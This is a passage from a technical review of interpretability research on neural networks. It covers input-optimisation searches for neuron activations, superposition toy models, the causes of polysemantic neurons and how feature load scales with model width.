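At least three explanations are therefore possible for a single mixed string, and each predicts something different:

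- If the search stopped at a local maximum, other starting points or ordinary text should give higher activations.
- If the string is an unnatural input that happens to excite the unit, its activation should be high, but strings with a fluency penalty and dataset examples should have a clearer theme.
- If the unit is polysemantic, several unrelated themes should each activate it strongly, in separate inputs as well as together.

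More than one of these can be true of the same unit, and one run is not enough to tell them apart. Without activations for Badger's strings, readers cannot check any of these predictions.

Researchers can also investigate polysemanticity without searching for inputs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the weights of an MLP neuron into several "channels", each with its own list of top tokens. For one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the channels included words about time, negation, and code for graphical interfaces. To test a channel, the researchers have a second language model write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not, then compare the activations. The channels come from the weights, so a local maximum in an input search cannot affect them.

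### Newer searches

To get past the limits of single-token changes, *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) added two steps to EPO that can alter many tokens at once. EPO-Assist sends the current strings to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds the rewritten versions to the pool. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a random selection of the rest, and has a second language model fill in the gaps.

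Graham and colleagues tested the methods on 102 dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B, counting only strings with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Dictionary features are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sparse sum of many such directions. EPO-Inpainting beat ordinary EPO on 60% of the features and lost on 37%. EPO-Assist beat it on 57% and lost on 38%, with a confidence interval that includes 50%. These are modest gains over a method that already beat the best dataset examples on about 95% of features. For one feature, the dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but the EPO methods got stronger activations with famous people from the past.

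The searches still often got stuck. Graham and colleagues also warn that cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of fluency, because it favours generic sentences and repeated words. A search with a strong fluency penalty could therefore return text that repeats one word, even if the unit does not respond most strongly to it.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) focuses on why searches get stuck. Its method first builds strings token by token, keeping several separate groups of the best ones (beam search). It then improves them by swapping tokens, with some swaps chosen using the gradient and others using the model's own predictions. It found a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of 486 dictionary features of Gemma 2 2B.

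GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the features in the same test, whereas Graham and colleagues had found EPO far ahead. Graham and colleagues excluded strings outside their fluency range, which removed most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency, ran EPO for only 50 rounds and gave GCG six independent starting points.

Two of their further tests are especially relevant to mixed strings. In the first, they checked whether the gradient estimate identifies good replacements. The estimate is useful but very noisy. Improvements came almost equally often from high- and low-ranked tokens, although the highest-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

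In the second, they ran GCG three times from the same starting string. The final activations typically differed by 20% of the feature's highest activation on real text, so the random choices within a run can change the result even when the starting string is the same.

They also asked three people, one of them an author, to rate strings for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious one that matches the dataset examples). For GCG, the ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645), and the great majority of strings that beat the best dataset example were interpretable. Most of the unreadable strings activated their features only weakly. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce directions with a single meaning, so an incomplete search is a more natural explanation for these strings than polysemanticity.

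*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a related method that avoids strange inputs by optimising a description of the feature. A second language model uses a candidate label, such as "animal", to predict where the feature will be active in a text. Gradient descent then changes the label to improve the predictions.

### Does depth or width make the search harder?

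Four of these studies looked at different depths within one model:

| Study | Model | Measure | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baeumel and colleagues | BERT | activation from optimised vectors | falls in later layers |
| Bäuerle and Wexler | BERT | recovery of a sentence from a whole layer's activations | harder in later layers |
| Thompson and colleagues | Pythia 12B | match between the residual stream and a random direction | lowest in the middle layers |
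| Cardoso and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | activation compared with the best dataset example | GCG weakens in later layers; ADAPT stays fairly steady |

The first three results could occur even if the search did not fail more often, because the highest activation that any input can produce may be lower at some depths. Later layers of BERT may also keep less information about the exact words. In Bäuerle and Wexler's test, "duties" came back as "interests" and "sites" as "venues".

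The comparison on Gemma is more informative because it applied several search methods to the same features. GCG was the best of the older methods in the early layers, but a beam search without gradients did slightly better in the last ones. ADAPT, which combines the two approaches, performed more evenly across layers. At least part of the decline with depth therefore came from the search method. Search failure could plausibly explain the change between blocks 4 and 32 of Llama 30B too, although Badger used a different method on a different model.

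There is much less evidence about width. None of these studies ran the same search on models of several sizes, and Cardoso and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Width does not change the number of possible inputs in a search over tokens, but it does change how many numbers ascent on embeddings can adjust. Five vectors have 20,480 adjustable numbers in Llama 7B and more in a wider model, which gives the search more room to move away from every real token. This could make decoded strings worse in larger models even if their units were no more polysemantic, but it remains untested.

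Deep image models have been similarly difficult to visualise. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that earlier methods needed various tricks to produce readable pictures and were hard to scale to deeper networks. Its proposed solution, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which sets where its peaks fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes so that the image stays close to natural ones, and optimises only the phases. The search can move edges and textures, but it cannot build up the fine noise that an unrestricted search produces. This gave readable visualisations of large modern networks without a second, generative network. Changing the search was enough to improve the pictures, so the search was at least partly responsible for the earlier failures.

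Some networks may be harder to interpret than others. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports a human study in which a vision transformer was harder to interpret than two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. The estimated gap between the transformer and ResNet50, which has 50 layers, was larger than the gap between the transformer and VGG16, which has 16, so the number of layers alone does not explain the ranking. The networks also differ in architecture, so the study cannot isolate the effect of size.

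The closest thing text has to a fixed set of wave magnitudes is a fluency penalty. When Cardoso and colleagues added one to GCG, stronger penalties lowered the activations. Their raters judged strings from only one penalty strength, and those strings were no easier to interpret.

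## How superposition lets one neuron answer to several features

Even a perfect search could return a mixed string if the unit responds to several features. The leading explanation for such units is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in networks small enough for them to inspect every weight.

### The toy model

The network receives a list x of n numbers, each of which stands for one feature, such as whether a text is in Korean. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

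h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of learned offsets, or biases. Training adjusts W and b to make the output x′ as close as possible to x, by minimising

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The m entries of h correspond to the units of a real layer. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature i.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's estimate of feature i is

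Wᵢ · h = |Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ

The first term is the feature itself. The second is interference, the amount that other active features add to or subtract from the estimate. A space with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more than m features in it must have some interference.

Without the ReLU, the network is linear and never gains from superposition. Elhage and colleagues ran one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when all the features were always active, but it stored more of them as they became active less often. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, where one feature's direction is exactly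 the negative of the other's. At high sparsity all the features overlapped, including the most important ones.

### Why rare features can share dimensions

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use three features in two dimensions to show how the ReLU helps. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three estimates are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU turns them into the correct values, t, 0 and 0. However, if all three features are active with equal values, their directions cancel out and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder could distinguish the two inputs.

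Sharing therefore works well on inputs with one active feature and can fail on inputs with several. Elhage and colleagues make this precise by splitting the loss according to the number of active features:

L = (1 − S)ⁿ Lₙ + … + (1 − S) Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + Sⁿ L₀

As S approaches 1, the last two terms, which cover inputs with one active feature or none, dominate. For example, with 20 features each active 1% of the time, only about 1.7% of inputs have two or more active features. If each is active half the time, almost every input has at least two. Some positive interference remains even with one active feature. A negative bias can remove this interference if it is small, but it also shrinks the genuine values.

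The three-feature example also shows how units become polysemantic. If the first direction lies along the first coordinate, the two entries of h are

h₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃
h₂ = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃

Both coordinates respond to more than one feature, but the input that maximises h₂ contains only the second feature, because the third lowers h₂. Feature visualisation would therefore show only the second feature, even though the coordinate is polysemantic. The third would appear only if the search minimised h₂ instead.

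### Two features in one dimension

With two features and a single hidden number, it is possible to calculate exactly when sharing pays. In Shi and colleagues' version, each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. The antipodal solution sets W = [1, −1], so h = x₁ − x₂, and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

| Active features | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
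|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Sharing the neuron has an expected error of 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the second has an expected error of p, so sharing is better when 2p² < p, or p < ½. At p = 0.05 the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing reduces the error by a factor of ten. If the network instead outputs the average value p for the second feature, the expected error is p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p < ⅓.

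The ReLU is essential here because the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore make a feature look badly stored when a simple nonlinear readout would recover it almost perfectly.

Whether sharing is better also depends on how important each feature is. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance I. Dropping the second feature and outputting 0 for it gives a loss of Ip, while sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p², so sharing is better when p < I/(1 + I). For I = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.09, so a minor feature has to be rare before letting it interfere with a major one reduces the loss.

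Elhage and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by training networks on their own continuous features across a grid of sparsities and importances. Depending on the settings, the networks dropped the second feature, represented both features in the same dimension, or used the dimension only for the second. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt, as their calculations had predicted.

With more features, a network has to divide its available dimensions among them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper by Scherlis and colleagues, analyses a related model in which each feature receives a capacity between 0 and 1. In this model, features share dimensions only when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them. Shi and colleagues note that such sharing happens only for features with a kurtosis above 3, the value for a bell curve. Rare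 features easily meet this condition. A yes-or-no feature present in 1% of inputs has a kurtosis of about 98.

### From shared dimensions to polysemantic neurons

The hidden numbers in the basic toy model have no preferred basis, so they resemble coordinates of the residual stream more than MLP neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. At each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks with 10 features and 5 neurons and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were common, each neuron represented one of them. As features became rarer, neurons began to represent two or more, in some networks alongside neurons that represented only one.

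This hidden layer only copies its input, so the ReLU serves no purpose and the network learns to work around it. In a more realistic task, the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature. This takes two ReLU neurons per feature if features don't share neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network could also do this for features in superposition, so neurons shared between features can perform computations on them as well as store them.

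In the toy networks, features that often occur together tend to get directions at right angles, while features that rarely or never occur together tend to overlap. Korean text and HTTP requests, which are among the inputs that activate the neuron Bricken and colleagues describe, therefore seem natural candidates for sharing a neuron. An input that combined the two would activate such a neuron strongly but would look unlike ordinary text, whereas dataset examples would show them in separate passages.

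In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) stored word lists from real internet text in small networks, so that the features had realistic correlations. Some networks placed related words close together, because interference between words that occur together can help reconstruct them. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, made this more likely. A unit in such a network could respond to many features with an obvious common theme, and its optimised input would then look coherent even though the features were in superposition.

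### When a polysemantic neuron gives a mixed input

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a neuron responds to three features with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and a prompt has 12 token slots. Each token provides evidence for one feature, with n₁, n₂ and n₃ tokens for the three features.

If every token adds the same amount of evidence, the activation is

a = n₁ + 0.8n₂ + 0.6n₃

Replacing a token for the first feature with any other token lowers the activation. The optimised prompt therefore contains 12 tokens for the first feature and shows neither of the two unrelated features the neuron also responds to. It reaches an activation of 12, while a prompt split 6, 4 and 2 among the three features reaches only 10.4.

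Suppose instead that repeated evidence counts for less and less, and that evidence for each feature grows as the square root of its number of tokens:

a = √n₁ + 0.8√n₂ + 0.6√n₃

One more token for feature i now adds about wᵢ/(2√nᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight and nᵢ is its number of tokens. At the best split, this gain is the same for all three features, so nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ². That gives 6, 3.84 and 2.16 tokens, which round to 6, 4 and 2. This mixed prompt reaches 4.9, compared with 3.5 for the pure one.

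The result depends on how strong the saturation is, and saturation is not the only thing that can favour a mixture:

| How evidence adds up | Best split | Its activation | Activation of the pure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 12 |
| As n to the power 0.9 | 11, 1, 0 | 9.45 | 9.36 |
| As the square root of n | 6, 4, 2 | 4.90 | 3.46 |
| In proportion to n, then rescaled to a fixed length | 5, 4, 3 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

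The last row is a simplified version of layer normalisation. It assumes that the three features have perpendicular directions and that the residual stream contains nothing else. The activation is then (n₁ + 0.8n₂ + 0.6n₃)/√(n₁² + n₂² + n₃²). More tokens for the first feature make the vector longer, but the rescaling cancels this out, so only adding the other features raises the activation. In a real model, the stream contains much more than these three features, which would weaken the effect.

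Superposition leads to a mixed optimised input only if the neuron responds positively to several features, and if saturation or some other interaction between tokens makes a combination of those features activate the neuron more strongly than repeating one of them.

In the Llama experiment, Badger's search summed a coordinate's values at five positions. If the value at each position depended only on the token there, the best string would be the best token repeated five times, no matter how many features the coordinate had. A mixed string could be the true optimum only if tokens affected one another through attention.

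Evidence from real neurons is conflicting. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly tend to be more alike than those that activate it less. The "example" neuron in Pythia 12B fits this pattern, but neuron 1000 in layer 3 does not, because its strongest prompts were still mixed. Researchers could measure saturation directly by giving a neuron prompts with 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens for the same feature, then replacing some of them with tokens for another feature.

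### Other causes of polysemanticity

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough room to give every feature its own. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) show how this can result from random initial weights. Their network is similar to the basic toy model but has at least as many neurons as features. A penalty that favours sparse activations gradually concentrates each feature in a single neuron, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight for that feature.

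Sometimes the same neuron has the largest initial weight for two features. With m neurons, this happens to any given pair with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. If they have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the output ReLU can tell them apart and nothing pushes them apart during training. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

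(n²/2) × (1/m) × (1/2) = n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range matched the formula well. Avoiding such collisions by adding neurons would require roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

It is less clear how often this happens in language models. No training input for the network contained two features at once, and one reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agree that the result depends on this assumption, but they consider it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. They acknowledge that their sparsity penalty is uncommon in practice. As in the antipodal case, the two features have opposite signs, so a search for the highest activation would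 find only one.

Features may also have directions at right angles that do not line up with the neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored along the two axes of a plane and then rotated by 45 degrees. The values of the two units become

h₁ = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂
h₂ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂

When two features in a two-dimensional space are rotated away from the axes, each unit responds to both, although there are as many dimensions as features and the features don't interfere. Reversing the rotation recovers them perfectly. This kind of mixing is the default in the residual stream, so a polysemantic residual coordinate is very weak evidence of superposition.

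A neuron may also respond to only one feature, which looks like several because people do not recognise it. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical unit that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. The unit becomes more active when a system gets warmer or when two separate gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy might conclude that it responds to two unrelated things. The optimised input for such a unit could look mixed.

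A simpler version of this problem is common in language models. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron that responds to text about both lenders and riversides may just be responding to the word "bank". They compared MLP activations in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. The study covered 407 words with more than one meaning.

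In every model, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning (an average similarity of 0.117 versus 0.076 in Llama 2 70B). Of the input pairs that contained such words and activated supposedly polysemantic GPT-2 neurons, about 57% shared a word form. However, when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, they reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this a conservative estimate, but it leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained by word form.

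A neuron that responds to the word form "bank" should have mixed dataset examples but clean optimised inputs. The examples would include text about both financial banks and rivers, but the optimisation could just repeat "bank". Word form therefore cannot explain an optimised input of unrelated tokens, such as "called planlearason current", although an unfamiliar abstract feature could.

### Telling the causes apart

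Because all these causes can produce the same neuron responses, researchers need other observations to distinguish them:

| Cause | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Superposition | more features can be read back than the layer has dimensions, and their directions overlap |
| Incidental collisions | features share a neuron although others are free, and the pairs change when training starts from different random weights |
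| Misaligned basis | the feature directions are at right angles, and a rotation gives each feature its own axis |
| One abstract feature | new examples of the proposed concept also activate the neuron |
| Word form | the neuron responds to the same word in every sense, but not to synonyms |

The easiest test to run checks whether a neuron detects a single abstract feature. The forum explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a vision neuron that responds to cats and cars. If the neuron detected sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers have run experiments of this kind and found responses only to cats and cars. This rules out sleekness, but the neuron could still detect another shared property that no one has thought to test.

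Comparing networks trained from different random weights can help explain why a neuron responds to a particular group of inputs, but it is not conclusive. Elhage and colleagues point out that correlations in the data strongly influence which features share dimensions, so superposition could produce similar groups in separately trained models. A single abstract feature could also produce the same group in each model. Groups that change with each training run would better fit chance collisions or an arbitrary basis.

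The tests for the first three causes are harder because they require the feature directions, which researchers know in a toy model but have to estimate in a language model. Sparse autoencoders provide estimates, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that such methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so the review describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Clear patterns in the activations are not enough evidence either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions were coherent about as often as those for trained neurons.

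Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. They describe one relevant experiment, in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On simple logical tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, most of all where many features had shared neurons. The improvement suggests that sharing neurons had reduced accuracy, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But widening a layer does not necessarily make its neurons less polysemantic, because a network with features left to store can use the extra dimensions for those and share neurons as much as before.

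## How many features a layer must represent as models grow

A larger model may have more features to represent, but it also has more dimensions in which to represent them. Superposition predicts more crowded units in larger models only if the number of features grows faster than the number of dimensions. The feature load of a layer is n/d, where n is the number of features it represents and d is its number of dimensions. In the residual stream, d is the width, which is 4,096 in Llama 7B and 6,656 in Llama 30B. If the 7B model represented a million features there, its load would be about 244. The 30B model would need 1.625 million features to have the same load.

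### How many directions fit

A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, but many more if they may overlap slightly. The overlap of two unit vectors is their dot product. Each entry of a random unit vector is about 1/√d in size, so the dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each about 1/d in size with a random sign. These terms mostly cancel, leaving a typical overlap of 1/√d, which is 0.016 at the width of Llama 7B and 0.012 at that of Llama 30B.

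The number of directions that fit within a fixed overlap ε grows exponentially with d. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), and n directions form about n²/2 pairs. The expected number of pairs over the limit is therefore below n²e^(−dε²/2). When that is less than 1, at least one set of n directions has no such pair. This is true for every n up to

n = e^(dε²/4)

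For ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees room for about 28,000 directions at width 4,096 and about 17 million at width 6,656. A 63% increase in width therefore raises the guaranteed number 600-fold.

Shi and colleagues give the Welch bound, which implies that when features far outnumber a layer's d dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√d. Under a related bound, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least n/d − 1 on average, where n/d is the feature load. A higher load therefore forces more overlap, but a feature interferes with reading the others only on inputs where it is active.

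### How many can be active at once

Suppose that k features are active, each with a value of 1, and that the next layer reads another feature by taking the dot product with its direction. Each active feature adds or subtracts about 1/√d. Because the signs are random, the total interference is typically

√(k/d)

If we assume 50 active features for illustration, this is 0.11 in Llama 7B and 0.09 in Llama 30B, compared with a signal of 1 when the feature is present. The formula does not contain n because inactive features add nothing.

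This is an average, and an unlucky combination can be much worse. If all 50 features pushed the readout in the same direction, the interference would be 50/√d, or 0.78 in the 7B model and 0.61 in the 30B model. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how wide a layer must be to keep the error within ε for every combination of k active features. It is enough to keep each overlap within ε/k, which random directions do when d is of the order of k² log n. Garg and colleagues prove that other arrangements cannot do much better, even if the readout includes a bias and a nonlinear function.

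The requirement is weaker if the decoder may search for the sparsest set of features that would produce the observed vector. This is the classical result of compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. The table compares the two, with 50 active features out of 10 million:

| Decoder | Width needed, in order of magnitude | Value for k = 50, n = 10 million | If n doubles | If k doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
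| Search for the sparsest explanation | k log(n/k) | 610 | +6% | +89% |
| One fixed linear readout | k² log n | 40,000 | +4% | +300% |

These values are not predictions of what Llama can store, because they leave out constant factors and the dependence on ε, but they do show that the number of active features matters far more than the total. Each part of a transformer block starts by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so the linear condition is closer to what the model has to satisfy.

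Features can be read out linearly if their directions are nearly orthogonal, but near-orthogonality isn't necessary. Garg and colleagues show that the directions of two features, such as "cat" and "happy", can overlap considerably if the model reads each feature along a separate direction perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

### The cost of computing with features

A block also has to compute new features, such as "a question in Korean" from "a question" and "in Korean". If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 when their feature is present and 0 when it is absent, a single neuron can do this with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both are present. But doing this for every pair of 1,000 features, with a separate neuron for each, would take 499,500 neurons.

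*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that detects pairs of features using shared neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are present. To check for a particular pair, the next layer averages the outputs of the neurons that read both features. Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but their effect on the average is small if few features are present.

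Such a neuron's activation equals the number of features from its subset that are present, minus one. An input containing every feature in the subset would activate it most strongly, so a perfect search for the most activating input would return a mixture of unrelated features. This network is a mathematical construction, but it shows that a mixed input can be the correct result for a useful neuron.

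The main theorem for inputs in superposition requires a width of about the square root of the number of input features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, the two-thirds power. Shi and colleagues calculate that in the version without superposed inputs, the logarithmic factor for a million features is about 25 billion. For networks with many layers, Hänni and colleagues add error-correcting layers and find that a network of width d can emulate a circuit about d^1.5 wide.

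*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives an upper limit by counting. Suppose one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of c such pairs, depending on its parameters. There are at least c! possible lists, so the parameters must contain about c log c bits to specify one. A layer of width d has about d² parameters. If each stores a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most about d²/log d features, far fewer than the exponential number it could store.

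From the width of Llama 7B to that of 30B, this limit grows by a factor of 2.5, while the width grows by a factor of 1.6. The number of computed features per unit could therefore increase by about half without exceeding the limit. Shi and colleagues caution that the limit applies to a design that can handle every task in a family. A particular function may need much less, which is why the all-pairs network of Hänni and colleagues can do better. The limit also doesn't measure how many features Llama actually computes.

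### Crowding and interference can move in opposite directions

If a layer with d units represents n features, and each feature involves s units, then each unit takes part in ns/d features on average. For example, with a million features and 100 units per feature, each residual coordinate of Llama 7B would take part in about 24,400 features, while each coordinate of Llama 30B would take part in only about 15,000. The average for Llama 30B would exceed that for Llama 7B only if n rose above 1.625 million in the larger model. The same threshold applies to MLP neurons if their number grows in proportion to the width.

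The calculation assumes that s stays the same. If features point in random directions in the residual stream, every feature involves nearly every coordinate, so s is about equal to d. Each coordinate then helps represent nearly all n features, and that number rises with n, although each feature contributes less to any one coordinate as the width grows.

The next table shows three possible changes between Llama 7B and 30B, again with s fixed. Each starts from the 7B model with 50 active features and an interference of 0.11.

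| Assumption about n | Change in n | Change in features per unit | Interference with 50 active features | Interference if k grows with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | × 1 | × 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| grows with the width | × 1.6 | × 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| grows with the width squared | × 2.6 | × 1.6 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

If the number of features n grows with the square of the width but the number of active features stays at 50, each unit takes part in more features while the interference falls. The larger model could therefore read its features more accurately even though its units are harder to interpret, so better performance in larger models is not evidence that their units are less polysemantic.

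Every block of Llama 30B has the same width, so feature load could explain the change in Badger's results between blocks 4 and 32 only if block 32 represents many more features than block 4.

### Why the size of a dictionary is not a count

The obvious way to estimate n is to train a sparse autoencoder and count its dictionary features. The largest published dictionaries are for commercial models. According to Adler and Shavit, Anthropic identified about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet in its 2024 study *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The largest dictionary in that study had about 34 million entries, but most were never active on a large sample of text. Anthropic thought it quite likely that the set of features it had found was orders of magnitude short of complete. In the same year, OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4.

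These numbers do not show which model has more features, because researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ten models, including seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and gives each a dictionary of 16,384 features. The smallest Pythia model has a width of 768 and the largest a width of 5,120. Dividing dictionary size by width gives an apparent feature load that falls from 21 to 3, but only because the researchers used the same dictionary size for every model. They also set the number of active features to 20 for every model, so the dictionaries do not measure k either.

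Larger dictionaries also tend to divide features more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, one direction for place names might split into separate directions for cities and rivers. If splitting never stopped, the number of features would depend entirely on how finely a researcher chose to divide them.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there is a fixed set of features to find. In their theory, a dictionary too small to hold them all recovers the most common features, and a larger one keeps those and adds rarer ones. They also predict that a broad feature that splits as the dictionary grows will return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad feature and its narrower versions.

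The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, though some broad features disappeared and then returned. When dictionaries were trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of their features matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the share was mostly 0% and at most 15%.

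This is good evidence that dictionary features are not arbitrary, but it does not establish how many there are. The researchers describe the true number as unknown and probably very large. They also acknowledge earlier findings that dictionaries can differ when only the random starting weights change. Their experiments used embedding models, so the results may not carry over to the middle layers of a model like Llama.

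A dictionary also leaves part of each activation vector unexplained. Some of this residue, often called dark matter, could be rare features that a larger dictionary would find, but it could also have a structure that doesn't fit one direction per feature. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which some quantities varied along curves and some concepts took up several dimensions. A dictionary might need many directions to approximate one such curve, which would make the feature count too high. Researchers therefore can't convert the size of the residue into a number of missing features.

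### Superposition and loss in larger models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) investigated whether interference explains why larger models make better predictions. They began with networks similar to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The main networks compressed 10,240 features into 8 to 1,024 dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and on average one was active at a time.

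The researchers controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the networks represented the most common features and dropped most of the others, so the loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. Negative weight decay pulled every feature's vector towards a length of 1, and the networks represented all the features in overlapping directions. The loss was then roughly proportional to 1/d for three frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89.

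The geometry predicts this, since the typical squared overlap between directions is about 1/d. The loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features, so it behaved like k/d, the square of the interference calculated earlier. The rule no longer holds when a few features are much more common than the rest. The loss then comes mainly from rare features, whose directions overlap more.

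Liu and colleagues compared these results with four families of real language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used its row in the unembedding matrix as its direction. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

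L = C/d^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on size. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. An earlier scaling law, from the Chinchilla models, implies a value of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The agreement suggests, but does not establish, that interference causes the loss. Larger models are usually wider and have more blocks, and Liu and colleagues expect the processing in those blocks to affect the loss too. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether changes in interference predict changes in loss.

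The study provides little evidence about how n grows, because vocabulary size does not depend on the model's width. Llama's 32,000 tokens give 7.8 tokens per dimension in the 7B model and 4.8 in the 30B model, so the larger model is less crowded by this measure.

The toy networks can give any of three answers, depending on which features count as represented:

- When superposition was weak, a network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, so the load stayed close to 1 at every width.
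- When superposition was strong and every feature counts, n was fixed and the load fell as the width grew.
- When superposition was strong but only features with directions longer than 1 count, n was about d²/2 until the features ran out. The load therefore increased with width at first and then fell.

For Llama, d²/2 is 8.4 million at the 7B model's width and 22 million at the 30B model's. If the last pattern applied to Llama's more abstract features, the load could increase by a factor of 1.6 between the two models with more than 22 million such features available, and would fall with fewer than 8.4 million. The toy networks provide no estimate of how many are available in real text.

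### What is known about how n grows

None of these studies measures n across a family of models of different sizes. Some theories of scaling assume that networks learn features or skills in order of importance, so larger models would represent rarer ones that smaller models leave out. This is plausible, but lower loss alone is not evidence for it, because the toy networks of Liu and colleagues also had lower loss when they were wider, even when they already represented every feature.

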